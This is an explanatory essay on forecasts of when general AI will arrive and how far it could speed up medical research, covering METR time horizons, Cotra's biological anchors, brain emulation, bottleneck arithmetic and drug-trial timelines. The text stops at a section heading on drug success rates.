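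METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). One likely reason is that developers can train a model by trial and error on problems whose answers a computer can check, as in coding and mathematics. This is harder when success is ill-defined or takes a long time to confirm, as in choosing a research direction. Biologists face that sort of choice constantly, and an experiment may take months to show whether they chose well. The dates in the table are therefore probably too early for a "virtual biologist".

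The trend also depends on the assumption that multiplying a task's length by a given factor always adds the same amount of difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked this on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Tasks of 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Outside that range the assumption held fairly well, but few tasks were long enough to test it at the lengths that now matter.

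### Estimates from the brain's computing power

In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, wrote a draft report forecasting when "transformative AI" would arrive, meaning AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cotra based the dates on "biological anchors", which are amounts of computing found in nature.

Cotra began with an estimate by a colleague, Joseph Carlsmith, that a computer doing 10¹⁵ operations a second could more likely than not do what a human brain does. The next step was to estimate how much computing it would take to *train* such a system. One anchor was a human upbringing. A person of about 30 has lived for roughly 10⁹ seconds, which gives

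10¹⁵ × 10⁹ = 10²⁴ operations.

At the other extreme, Cotra estimated that all the nervous systems in our evolutionary history had performed about 10⁴¹ operations. Four anchors fell in between, three of them based on how much training data large neural networks need. Cotra gave those three a combined weight of 65%, the upbringing anchor 5% and the evolution anchor 10%. Cotra then used trends in spending, the price of computing and the efficiency of training methods to forecast when a developer could afford each amount, which gave a median of about 2050.

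The weights mattered because the anchors differ by a factor of 10¹⁷. Developers passed 10²⁴ operations in a single training run in 2022, and the resulting model could not do everything an adult can, so Cotra was right to give the upbringing anchor little weight. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected to the whole approach in 2021, arguing that machines use computing so differently from brains that the number of operations in a brain is little help in predicting when AI will arrive.

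In 2022 Cotra moved the median to 2040, partly because AI that automates AI research now seemed enough to set off the transformation, and such AI might be easier to train. In 2023 Cotra's median for AI that could do 99% of remote jobs was about 2036. The 2020 report had assumed that better methods would halve the computing needed for a given result every two to three years. Researchers at Epoch AI later estimated that the computing needed for language models had halved about every eight months. Cotra now works at METR and, in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026), forecasts from task lengths instead.

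### How the dates moved in 2026

The AI Futures Project publishes detailed forecasts and revises them often. Its best-known work is *AI 2027*, a scenario by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). When they published it, they thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AGI, though their medians were later. In December 2025, the project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model had. In April 2026, its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median for full coding automation from late 2029 to mid-2028.

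In August the group added a method based on "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up a company's programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2, with the part above 1 doubling every five months. An uplift of 20 would mark the point at which a company would sooner dismiss its programmers than give up AI for coding. To get there, the part above 1 has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes just over four doublings, or 21 months, and gives a date of spring 2028. METR had found an uplift of only 1.04 to 1.2 in a study that it thought biased downwards. Starting from 1.2, the same calculation gives spring 2029. Since even a large mistake about the current uplift moves the date by only a year, the forecast depends mainly on the growth continuing.

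In November, METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, worked out that AI alone had sped up progress 1.7 times. Even the most aggressive version of their August model had put the chance of this happening by then below 4%. All of them now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027, provided nobody deliberately slows development. At that point, an AI company would rather rely on AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They put the chance that AI can do *all* white-collar work before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

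Outsiders cannot check much of the evidence behind this change. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative, and much of the redacted material could be read in more than one way. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees with the direction of the change but puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50% and worries that some people are overreacting.

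LEAP's panel answered before any of this happened. Its experts expected AI to handle 3.4-hour software tasks with 80% reliability by the end of 2026, but METR had already measured 3.1 hours before the survey closed. The panel would probably give earlier dates for AGI today, especially since most forecasters had underestimated the previous 18 months of progress, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*.

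### How much of the spread comes from definitions

Company leaders give the earliest dates and the loosest definitions. On 25 July 2026, Sam Altman said on a podcast, "We are now, like, in the singularity". Mapping Ignorance's *We are not 'in the singularity' with AI* (2026) disputes this. In October the investor Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report predicted "AGI 2027". Lee (2026) points out in *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* that the report doesn't define AGI, so it is unclear how anyone will score the prediction.

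| Forecast | Event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI can replace all the human researchers at an AI company | 2027 |
| State of AI Report, October 2026 | "AGI", undefined | 2027 |
| Hassabis, 2026 | AI has every cognitive ability of the human mind | About 2030 |
| Metaculus, February 2026 | One system passes set tests, including one with a robot | 2031 (median) |
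| LEAP superforecasters, spring 2026 | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals at non-physical work, at limited cost | 2047 (median, if before 2100) |
| LEAP experts, spring 2026 | Same as above | 2050 (median, if before 2100) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply | 2047 (50% chance) |
| Grace and colleagues, 2023 | Machines can do every occupation better and more cheaply | 2116 (50% chance) |

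Some of this spread comes from definitions. An AI that can replace AI researchers might still be unable to practise law or fold laundry, so it should arrive before AI that can do everything. The two dates from the 2023 survey are 69 years apart, even though the respondents came from the same group.

But definitions can't explain the whole spread. The Metaculus definition requires a robot and LEAP's excludes physical work, yet the Metaculus date is almost 20 years earlier. LEAP's definition is stricter in other ways: its AGI has to cover every office occupation, stay within a cost limit and convince most of a panel. Those conditions could add several years, but they would add 20 only if progress slowed sharply just after AI passed the Metaculus tests. More likely, the two groups also disagree about how fast AI is improving.

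For medicine, the relevant event is the arrival of AI that can do a biologist's whole job. LEAP's definition covers this, but a superhuman AI researcher would not qualify unless it quickly produced successors that were good at everything else. 2027 is therefore a poor starting date for a medical forecast, and so is 2050, now that AI has moved faster than the panel expected. It makes more sense to give substantial weight to both the next five years and the 2040s, and to work out the medical forecast for each.

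### What today's AI owes to brain research

All of these forecasts assume AI of roughly the present kind, whose basic idea came from the brain. In 1943 Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts described a nerve cell as a simple logical switch, and artificial neural networks developed from that description. Studies of cat vision in the 1960s gave engineers the idea for networks that detect edges first and then combine them into shapes. Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, draws heavily on research into how animals learn.

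Brain research gave today's leading AI systems their starting point, but most of their recent progress has come from data, computing power and engineering. The Chinese technology site Huxiu's *人工智能八十年进化史* (2026) traces the 2012 breakthrough in image recognition to better training methods, a very large collection of labelled pictures and graphics chips that could do many calculations at once. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, came out of work on machine translation in 2017 and spread because it made good use of those chips. Backpropagation, the standard way of training networks, has no known exact counterpart in the brain. Slow progress in neuroscience would therefore not be a reason to expect general AI to arrive late.

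### Henry Markram and the Human Brain Project

Some researchers propose following the brain much more closely. In July 2009 the neuroscientist Henry Markram told an audience in Oxford that scientists could simulate a human brain within ten years. Markram led the Blue Brain Project in Switzerland, which was building a detailed simulation of rodent brain tissue. In 2013 the European Union launched the Human Brain Project, which had a similar goal and a planned budget of about €1 billion over a decade.

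The date passed without a simulated human brain. Blue Brain's best-known result, in 2015, was a simulation of a piece of rat brain with about 31,000 nerve cells, compared with some 86 billion in a human brain. In 2014, hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticising the Human Brain Project's aims and management. After a review, the project changed its leadership and turned towards shared tools and data. An essay on the website of the State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 (2025) credits Blue Brain with useful tools and data, but says several of its original goals were harder to reach than expected.

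The Human Brain Project ended in September 2023 after spending about €600 million. It left behind a detailed atlas of the human brain and EBRAINS, an online service where researchers share data and run simulations. The result closest to medical use was a method of building a simplified computer model of an epileptic patient's brain to help surgeons find where the seizures start. When the project ended, hospitals in France were testing the method in a clinical trial that had not yet reported results. The model treats whole regions of the brain as single units, so it didn't need the cell-by-cell simulation that Markram had promised.

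### Jeff Hawkins's theory

Jeff Hawkins, a handheld-computer engineer who founded the brain-research company Numenta, wants to copy the brain's principles without copying every cell. *A Thousand Brains* (2021) starts with the neocortex, the wrinkled outer layer of the brain, which contains about 150,000 narrow columns of cells. These columns look much alike throughout the neocortex, which suggests that they all do the same job.

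According to Hawkins, each column learns its own models of objects by tracking where on the object each sensation occurs. It does this with an internal grid like the one certain brain cells use to track an animal's position in a room. If someone touches a coffee cup with one finger, a column gets one sensation at one location, which could fit many objects. As the finger moves, each new sensation rules some of them out. With several fingers on the cup, several columns compare possibilities, which Hawkins calls voting, and can settle on "cup" at once.

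Hawkins concluded that today's neural networks lack real intelligence because they don't learn through movement or build models of this kind. Hawkins expected machines that did to transform this century as computers transformed the last one. That forecast is too broad to judge for decades. Since 2021, ordinary neural networks have become able to do much that seemed to require a new design, including long programming tasks and original mathematics.

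The theory is easier to test in robots, which do have to learn through movement. The Thousand Brains Project, which grew out of Numenta, has built Monty, an open-source system based on these principles. In 2025 its developers showed that Monty could learn to recognise 77 household objects in simulation from relatively little training. This suggests the approach can learn efficiently, but Monty is a very long way from general AI. A useful short-term indicator would be whether Monty or a similar system beats conventional neural networks on a standard robotics test.

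### Copying a whole brain

In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom of Oxford University published a roadmap for whole brain emulation. They forecast that if a model of the electrical activity of nerve cells captured enough detail, a human emulation should be possible before the middle of this century, and emulations of simple mammals one or two decades earlier. If an emulation also had to include the chemistry inside the cells, it would need far more computing power and would arrive later.

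*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an emulation from a simulation. A simulation gives the same outputs as the original, while an emulation also produces them through the same internal processes. The report uses the example of a language model trained on somebody's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably invent one. An emulation of the writer's brain would recall the memory or report that it was missing.

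To map a brain's wiring, or connectome, researchers preserve a dead brain, cut it into very thin slices, photograph them with an electron microscope and trace each cell from slice to slice. In 2008 the only complete connectome was of a tiny worm with 302 nerve cells. In 2024 researchers published one for an adult fruit fly, with about 139,000 nerve cells, and in 2025 another team mapped a cubic millimetre of mouse brain. AI now does most of the tracing, and people correct its mistakes. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the cost per nerve cell has fallen from $16,500 for the worm to about $100 in recent work on young zebrafish.

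At $100 per cell, a human brain would cost $8.6 trillion to map. *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) shows the cost falling towards $1 per cell by 2030, which would bring the total below $100 billion. Even $1 may be optimistic for mammals, because their nerve cells are larger and more complicated in shape, and correcting errors in the tracing takes more work.

A map of the wiring isn't enough, as the worm shows. Researchers have had its wiring diagram since 1986, and they still have no model that reproduces everything the worm does. The diagram shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each connection acts or how it changes. Zanichelli and colleagues describe what researchers would have to measure next:

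- The activity of more than 90% of the cells in one brain at the same time, in enough detail to detect each electrical pulse. Nobody has done this in any animal.
- Activity and wiring in the *same* individual, so that researchers can match what a cell did to how it was connected.
- The molecules at each connection, which affect its strength and behaviour.
- The response of the whole network when an experimenter switches particular cells on or off, since passive recording can fit several different models equally well.
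- The chemicals that change how large groups of cells behave, which most current models leave out.

They recommend doing all this first in worms, young zebrafish and fruit flies, to learn which details an emulation needs. A summary of the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* suggests that faithful emulation of brains with fewer than a million nerve cells is increasingly plausible, perhaps within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts emulation of a human brain a few decades away.

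That fits the 2008 roadmap only if "a few" means two or three. The roadmap's dates for simple mammals, roughly the 2030s, already look difficult to meet. Recording is further behind than mapping. Researchers can record about a million of a mouse's roughly 70 million brain cells at once, and no method comes close to recording every cell in a living human brain. On most of the forecasts above, general AI would arrive before a human emulation. It might speed up the mapping, as AI already has, but emulation would still require recordings from living brains.

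## How much AI could speed up research

Even if AI could do a biologist's whole job, medicine would not advance as fast as the AI could think, because cells take time to divide and mice to age, and a laboratory can run only so many experiments at once. People who agree on when such AI will arrive can therefore disagree widely about how much it would speed up research. The best-known estimate, Amodei's, is that research would go about ten times faster.

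### Amodei's compressed century

Amodei set out his argument in October 2024, in *Machines of Loving Grace*. It has four steps:

1. A few discoveries drive biology. About one major discovery a year, usually a new way to measure or alter living things, produces more than half of all progress. His examples include genome sequencing, the gene-editing method CRISPR, and CAR-T therapy, in which doctors reprogram immune cells to attack a cancer.
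2. The rate of these discoveries depends on how many talented researchers are looking for them.
3. Powerful AI would supply the talent and raise the rate at least tenfold.
4. At ten times the rate, 5 to 10 years would bring the progress that people alone would make in 50 to 100.

The second step needs the most support, and he offers three reasons for it. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests skill more than luck. Many discoveries could have come sooner. For example, biologists had known of the CRISPR system in bacteria since the 1980s but took another 25 years to turn it into a gene-editing tool. Finally, the successful projects were often small ones that few people thought promising.

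Each of these facts has another possible explanation. A scientist who makes one great discovery gets more money and better students, which makes a second one easier. In the 1980s, biologists had seen CRISPR only as an odd repeated pattern in bacterial DNA. They worked out its purpose only after they had sequenced enough bacteria and viruses to compare them, so for some of those 25 years they were waiting for data.

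AI could still make progress much faster even if major discoveries produced only half of it. If AI sped up those discoveries tenfold and left the rest unchanged, progress would be 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5 times as fast, and ten years would bring 55 years' worth. Amodei thinks most other progress follows from the major discoveries. If so, it would speed up too, perhaps after a delay.

He does not think that intelligence can overcome every obstacle, and he lists five things that limit it:

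- The speed of the physical world: cells and animals grow at their own pace, and many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.
- Data: particle physicists have plenty of theories but too few measurements to choose between them.
- Complexity: even a very powerful AI could predict a chaotic system only slightly further ahead than people can.
- Human constraints: laws, habits and the rules for clinical trials are slow to change.
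- Physical law: nothing travels faster than light, for example.

Because of these limits, Amodei doubts that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one. Too many experiments would have to work the first time, and expensive laboratories take time to build. But he is open to the idea of 1,000 years of progress in five to ten years. Both would require research to go at least 100 times as fast, but five to ten years leaves time for several rounds of experiments. He thinks there is a firm limit on how fast one line of research can go, and a much looser limit on how many can run at the same time.

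His medical predictions cover most of what people die of:

| Area | What Amodei thinks is possible | What might remain |
|---|---|---|
| Infectious disease | Reliable prevention and treatment of nearly all natural infections | Fast-evolving strains, such as those that resist many drugs |
| Cancer | At least 95% fewer cases and deaths | Some rare and difficult cancers |
| Genetic disease | Prevention by screening embryos, and cures by safer gene editing | Diseases that affect a large share of the body's cells |
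| Alzheimer's disease | Prevention | Damage already done |
| Diabetes, heart disease, autoimmune disease and others | Better treatment | Not specified |
| Mental illness | Cures for most of it | Conditions that come from the brain's structure, perhaps including psychopathy |
| Ageing | A lifespan of about 150 years | Proof, which might take longer than the decade |

He says he used no rigorous method to make the list and that its details are almost certainly wrong. The cancer figure is more optimistic than the trend he bases it on. He notes that death rates from cancer have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and concludes that human science would eliminate most cancer this century. At that pace, the death rate would fall by 64% in 50 years, 87% in 100 years and 95% in about 148 years. Some of the past decline also came from people giving up smoking, which faster biological research would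 not speed up.

### The bottleneck formula

A project can go only so much faster if some of its steps stay slow. Computer engineers have a formula for this, called Amdahl's law. Let *p* be the share of a project's time that AI can speed up, and let *s* be how many times faster AI makes that share. Then

speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

Take a ten-year project in which researchers spend six years reading, planning and analysing, and four waiting for cells, animals and equipment. Here *p* is 0.6. If AI makes the reading, planning and analysis ten times as fast, those six years become 0.6 and the project takes 4.6 years. The speed-up is 1/(0.4 + 0.06), or about 2.2. Even an infinitely fast AI would leave the four years of waiting, so the speed-up cannot exceed 2.5.

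| Share of time AI can speed up (*p*) | AI is 10 times faster | AI is 100 times faster | AI is infinitely fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 99% | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

For a project to go ten times as fast, AI has to speed up at least 90% of it. The 60% in the example is only an illustration, and the real share varies widely between projects. *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?* applies the same law to ordinary jobs. Workers can hand over well-defined problems to AI, but those are only part of the job, so the productivity gain is limited.

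### Running many projects at once

The formula gives the time each discovery takes, whereas Amodei predicts how many discoveries biology will make in a year. A field can make more discoveries by running more projects at the same time, so the formula does not refute his prediction.

Suppose a field has 100 of these ten-year projects under way, so ten finish each year. If AI shortens each project to 4.6 years, the field needs 460 under way at once to finish 100 a year. Millions of copies of an AI could easily do the thinking for all of them. But each project still needs four years of experiments, so about 400 would be in the laboratory at any time, up from 40. The field would need ten times as much laboratory space and equipment, and ten times as many animals and workers, unless AI could also reduce the number of experiments.

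Running more experiments would be expensive. In *Levers for Biological Progress*, a 2024 reply to Amodei's essay, Niko McCarty writes that making the DNA for a single human protein costs several hundred dollars, and that even a simple machine for copying DNA costs $1,500 to $50,000. Biologists already run fewer experiments than they would like because of the cost.

Extra projects also don't shorten the wait for the first result, which still takes 4.6 years. Discoveries that depend on one another have to be made in sequence. Amodei expects better measuring tools to reveal what causes Alzheimer's disease, and expects prevention to be fairly simple after that. If the tool, the cause and the treatment each took 4.6 years, the treatment would be ready for human trials after almost 14 years. A decade of progress at ten times the rate could therefore produce many discoveries without producing this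 treatment.

Amodei believes that many discoveries, perhaps most, do not depend on one another. He bases this on his own experience as a biologist and gives no count. One could check this by identifying which major discoveries of the past 50 years needed an earlier one.

### Shortening the slow part

Once AI is fast, almost all of the remaining gain comes from shortening the experiments. In the ten-year example, making AI 100 times faster at its share rather than 10 times would save only about half a year. Halving the time spent on experiments instead would save two years and raise the speed-up from 2.2 to 3.8.

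Researchers could run fewer experiments. Amodei expects AI to choose better experiments and to learn more from each round, so that the next round can go straight to the important question. Researchers could also make each experiment faster. McCarty says that copying a piece of DNA and inserting it into cells takes up to a week, partly because researchers grow the DNA inside *E. coli* bacteria, which divide every 20 minutes at best. Another bacterium, *Vibrio natriegens*, doubles in under ten minutes, and a method that needed no living cells could save a day or two. But human cells divide only about once a day, and studies of ageing have to wait for their subjects to age.

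The biggest saving would come from replacing slow experiments altogether, for example by testing a drug on cells in a dish or in a computer simulation instead of in an animal. How far this is possible also matters in economists' models of growth. In *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2017), Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones consider an economy with many tasks that are poor substitutes for one another. In their model, as machines take over more tasks, the essential tasks that are hard to improve increasingly determine how fast the economy grows.

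Economists use the elasticity of substitution to measure how easily one task can replace another. If it is zero, no amount of extra thinking can make up for a missing experiment. The bottleneck formula is the same as a standard version of their models with an elasticity of 0.5. The table keeps the 60% share and changes only the elasticity.

| Elasticity | Speed-up if AI is 10 times faster | Speed-up if AI is 100 times faster | Upper limit |
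|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.8 | 3.4 | 8.3 | 39 |
| 1 | 4.0 | 16 | None |

The upper limit on the research speedup rises from 2.5 times to 39 times when the elasticity of substitution rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and I know of no good measurement of that elasticity for biology.

A small disagreement about how far thinking can replace experiments can therefore turn into a huge disagreement about the speed of progress.

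This also bears on a criticism of Amodei from people who expect more of AI than he does. In *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, a LessWrong discussion, one participant objects that he seems to assume AI will stay only slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years after reaching their level. Amodei anticipates this objection in a footnote to his essay, where he says that AI probably will improve itself, but that extra intelligence will bring diminishing gains as other limits take over. The formula supports him if a much smarter AI only thinks faster, but the critic has the better case if it can learn from ten experiments what people learn from a thousand.

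### Why AlphaFold is a special case

AI can speed up almost all of a mathematician's work. A proof needs no laboratory, and a computer can check every step, so an AI can fail and try again thousands of times a day. This helps explain why AI solved famous mathematical problems in 2026 before it had cured any major disease.

Weather forecasting has similar advantages. Scientists know the equations that govern the atmosphere, have decades of measurements, and can check whether a forecast was right within days. According to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual review of the field, the FourCastNet 3 system produces a 60-day global forecast in under four minutes, 8 to 60 times faster than earlier methods.

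People often cite AlphaFold as evidence that AI can speed up biology, but it solved a problem unusually well suited to AI. As the online publication Transformer explained in August 2026, its developers could use the Protein Data Bank, a huge collection of protein structures in a clean, standard form. They also knew exactly what the program had to produce, a three-dimensional shape. Biologists could check its predictions because they already had ways to measure such shapes.

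Cancer has none of these advantages. The word covers more than 200 diseases, and cancer research has no equivalent of the Protein Data Bank. An effective treatment could be a simple chemical, a living cell or something else. A tumour also affects the rest of the body: before breast cancer spreads, its cells release proteins that prepare other organs for it to grow there. A researcher who knew the shape of every one of those proteins still wouldn't know how to stop them.

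Stanford HAI finds that the clearest breakthroughs across the sciences came in fields that already had good data. It also reports that GPN-Star, a genetics model with 200 million parameters, outperformed one with 40 billion. So building a larger model may not make up for missing data.

### The data argument

Many working biologists think that research is held back mainly by a shortage of measurements, and that cleverness cannot replace them. Martin Borch Jensen, who founded Gordian Biotechnology, told Transformer that AI will hit a bottleneck on questions that need "data that we can't scale". Jacob Kimmel, who runs the longevity company NewLimit, gave primate lifespan as an example. Each measurement takes decades, and nobody can make thousands of them.

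Old data is of limited help because scientists recorded it in paper notebooks and on ageing computers, often without noting details that later turned out to matter. The medicinal chemist Derek Lowe has written of "piles and piles of data" that nobody knows how to clean up, if it can be cleaned up at all.

Biologists also have far less theory to work from than weather forecasters do. McCarty writes that if a researcher moves a gene from a common plant into *E. coli*, nobody can predict whether the bacterium will make a working protein. Biologists still don't know what hundreds of *E. coli*'s genes do, even though it is the most studied microbe. When scientists deleted one important gene in mice, about 40% of the animals died soon after birth and the rest seemed entirely normal, probably because related genes took over its function.

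Optimists reply that AI will help to produce the missing data, and they have three main ways in mind.

**Better instruments** are the most convincing way to speed up research. *Transformer* objects that researchers can't watch a tumour's cells evolve, because measuring what is in a cell kills it. But McCarty describes a method called Live-seq, which draws a tiny amount of fluid from a living cell and reads which of its genes are active. Researchers can sample the same cell again later. The method covers only one type of molecule, but it shows that measuring a cell doesn't have to kill it. Costs can also fall quickly. Sequencing a human genome cost $100 million in 2001 and $700 in 2021. Making DNA became about 200 times cheaper after 2000, though its price stopped falling around 2020.

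**Automated laboratories** would let AI run experiments around the clock. Stanford HAI lists ChemAgents, a system in which a language model directs a robot that makes and improves chemicals. Biology is harder to automate. Kimmel points out that no machine can match the human hand, and laboratory work involves tasks such as holding a wriggling baby mouse. It also involves noticing things nobody planned to look for. McCarty quotes Sam Rodriques, head of the research organisation FutureHouse, whose laboratory took six months to find out that a project kept failing because a chemical was leaking from a rubber gasket. Rodriques thinks people will stay closely involved until a robot can detect an oily film on a dish and recognise that it shouldn't be there.

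**Simulation** would save the most time if it worked. Several groups are building "virtual cells", programs that predict how a cell will respond to a drug or a genetic change. Stanford HAI notes that researchers still have to confirm the predictions in a laboratory. McCarty hopes to see an accurate virtual cell in his lifetime, but he describes a chicken-and-egg problem in which AI would speed up experiments but first needs the results of many more of them.

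The reply is persuasive over several decades but weaker over five to ten years, because scientists would have to build the instruments, collect the data and train the simulations before they got most of the benefit. Problems involving single molecules should go faster, since experiments on them are short and often easy to repeat. Ageing and Alzheimer's disease should go much more slowly, since experiments on them are long and hard to repeat.

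### What AI has done for research so far

In August 2026, Amodei conceded that the most accurate criticism of AI companies, including his own, was that they had not yet delivered on their big promises to benefit the world. Transformer, which quotes the remark, reports that more than $70 billion went into bringing AI into the life sciences between 2020 and 2024.

AI has had a clearer effect on the number of papers scientists write. *Scientific production in the era of Large Language Models* (Kusumegi, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared authors who started using language models with similar authors who did not. The users' output rose by 36% on arXiv, which mainly hosts physics, mathematics and computing papers, by 53% on the biology site bioRxiv, and by 60% on the social science site SSRN. The study excluded papers on core AI topics so that growth in AI research would not distort the result.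 An analysis of who gains most from help with English found that one group's output on bioRxiv rose by 89%.

These figures may overstate the effect if people tend to start using AI when they are already about to publish a lot. Thomas Renault and two colleagues published a critical comment on the study in 2026. *A robust association between LLM use and scientific productivity* (2026) examines whether the timing of adoption could explain the link between AI use and publishing more, and defends that link. Even if AI does cause people to publish more, more papers do not necessarily mean more discoveries.

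*Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (Hao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 41.3 million papers from several eras of AI. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.4 years earlier. Ambitious or well-funded scientists may be more likely to use AI, so AI probably did not cause the whole difference. The study also found that research that uses AI covers a narrower range of topics and concentrates in areas that already have plenty of data. This is a concern for medicine because the diseases that scientists understand least are often those with the least data.

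Faster work may also be less careful. Duede, Gross and colleagues (2026), in *The unintended consequences of large language models as a labor-augmenting technology*, built a mathematical model of how researchers divide their time. Suppose a scientist could spend another month improving a paper. If AI cuts the time needed for a new paper from four months to two, that month could produce half a new paper rather than a quarter, so the scientist has more reason to start the next paper instead. The model also predicts that researchers will become choosier about what they publish if AI mainly helps them find promising projects, and less choosy if it mainly helps them write up data they already have.

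*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) examined a decade of research and found that language models had only a limited effect on science as a whole, with research continuing along established trends. It may be too early to see a larger effect, since a biology experiment planned with a 2025 model might not appear in a journal until 2027.

A few AI systems have also proposed ideas that laboratory experiments supported. Stanford HAI reports that researchers validated Google's AI Co-Scientist, a group of AI agents that suggest and criticise hypotheses, in three areas of biomedicine. It suggested existing drugs that might work against a form of leukaemia, and some of them slowed the growth of cancer cells in a dish. It identified possible targets for treating liver scarring, which researchers tested on small clumps of human liver tissue. It also proposed an explanation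 for how certain pieces of DNA spread between bacteria, which a human team had already worked out but not yet published. The AI produced this explanation quickly, but the evidence for it came from the team's experiments.

Few such discoveries had been confirmed when Stanford HAI compiled its report. In tests included in the report, AI agents scored 39% on a set of research tasks, while experts with doctorates scored 84%. The agents used older models, and current ones would probably do better. The shortage of laboratory time is likely to last longer than this gap. Scientists cannot test every molecule or hypothesis that AI proposes, and they are reluctant to spend money on one without a good reason to expect results.

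### AI research as a test case

AI should be able to speed up AI research more easily than biology, because most of the work happens on computers and doesn't depend on how fast animals age. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, identifies two bottlenecks. A company has limited computing power for experiments, and training a new model can take months. Forethought thinks both will slow progress but may not stop it from accelerating, because better methods have repeatedly reduced the computing power needed for experiments and training.

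Specialists disagree about how much AI will speed up research. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, January 2026), a report on an expert workshop, describes some observers who think full automation is coming and could lead to very rapid progress. Others see AI as one more software tool for researchers.

In October, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on a new model, found "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of the company's AI research. AI had automated some parts of the work, but people remained involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) adds that AI wrote most of Google's production code, yet about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The bottleneck formula would predict this pattern if writing code were no longer the slow step.

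The following month Koray Kavukcuoglu, a senior executive at Google DeepMind, gave a different impression when he called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the laboratory's recent gains, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both accounts could be true. If each improvement is harder to find than the last, a company may need more and more help from AI just to maintain its usual pace. The setting may also have affected what each account emphasized, since an acceleration would be a warning sign in a safety report and good publicity in an interview.

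Neither account supports a tenfold speed-up today, and METR's estimate for Anthropic is only about twofold. AI companies have the newest models and staff who know how to use them, and they rarely have to wait for experiments on living things. Biologists have none of these advantages, so a tenfold speed-up in biology would require much better AI than today's. It would also require many more laboratories, unless that AI could replace most experiments.

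## How long an AI-discovered drug takes to reach patients

A drug that AI designs in a week still has to go through years of tests in people, and most drugs fail them. Better AI could bring more cures by raising the share of drugs that pass, without shortening the tests or getting each cure to patients sooner.

### From target to pharmacy

Suppose a company wants to treat a disease that scars the lungs. Its researchers look for a target, which is a molecule (usually a protein) that helps drive the disease. Chemists then design a compound that acts on the target and adjust it until it is strong enough and stays in the body long enough. If the compound looks safe in animals, the company can ask to test it in people.

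Phase I checks safety and finds a suitable dose, usually in 20 to 100 people. Phase II tests for signs of benefit in up to several hundred patients. Phase III compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment, usually in 300 to 3,000 patients. If the results are good, the company applies to a regulator for approval.

| Stage | Average years | Share of drugs that go on |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a target and designing a molecule | 4.5 | |
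| Safety tests in animals | 1.0 | |
| Phase I | 2.3 | 52.0% |
| Phase II | 3.6 | 28.9% |
| Phase III | 3.3 | 57.8% |
| Application and review | 1.3 | 90.6% |

The success rates come from a study of 9,704 drug programmes from 2011 to 2020 by BIO, the US biotechnology industry's trade association. *Valuation of Medical Innovation in Orphan Diseases* gives the durations from Phase I onwards, which add up to 10.5 years. The durations of the two stages before Phase I are older estimates from *Changing R&D models in research-based pharmaceutical companies*. The whole path takes 16 years on these figures, though OpenAI's *Reigniting the Discovery Engine for Tomorrow's Cures* (2026) estimates 12 to 15.

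To find the chance that a drug entering Phase I will win approval, multiply the four success rates:

0.520 × 0.289 × 0.578 × 0.906 = 0.079

That is 7.9%, or about one drug in 13. Some of the other 12 may have worked, because companies also drop drugs that seem unlikely to make money.

AI has so far had the most effect on the first 5.5 years. Even if AI eliminated those years, the whole path would be only about 1.5 times as fast, by the bottleneck formula. Regulatory review accounts for little of the remaining time. *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals* finds that the FDA's median review time fell from 26.6 months before a 1992 reform to 9.9 months in recent years. Trials, meanwhile, lengthened from an average of 83.1 months in 2008–2013 to 89.8 months in 2014–2018, according to OpenAI. Roland (2026), in *IQVIA Institute's Global R&D Trends 2026 Report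 Finds Credible Signal*, explains that development slowed again in 2025 because companies took longer to enrol patients and left longer gaps between trials.

### What higher success rates would change

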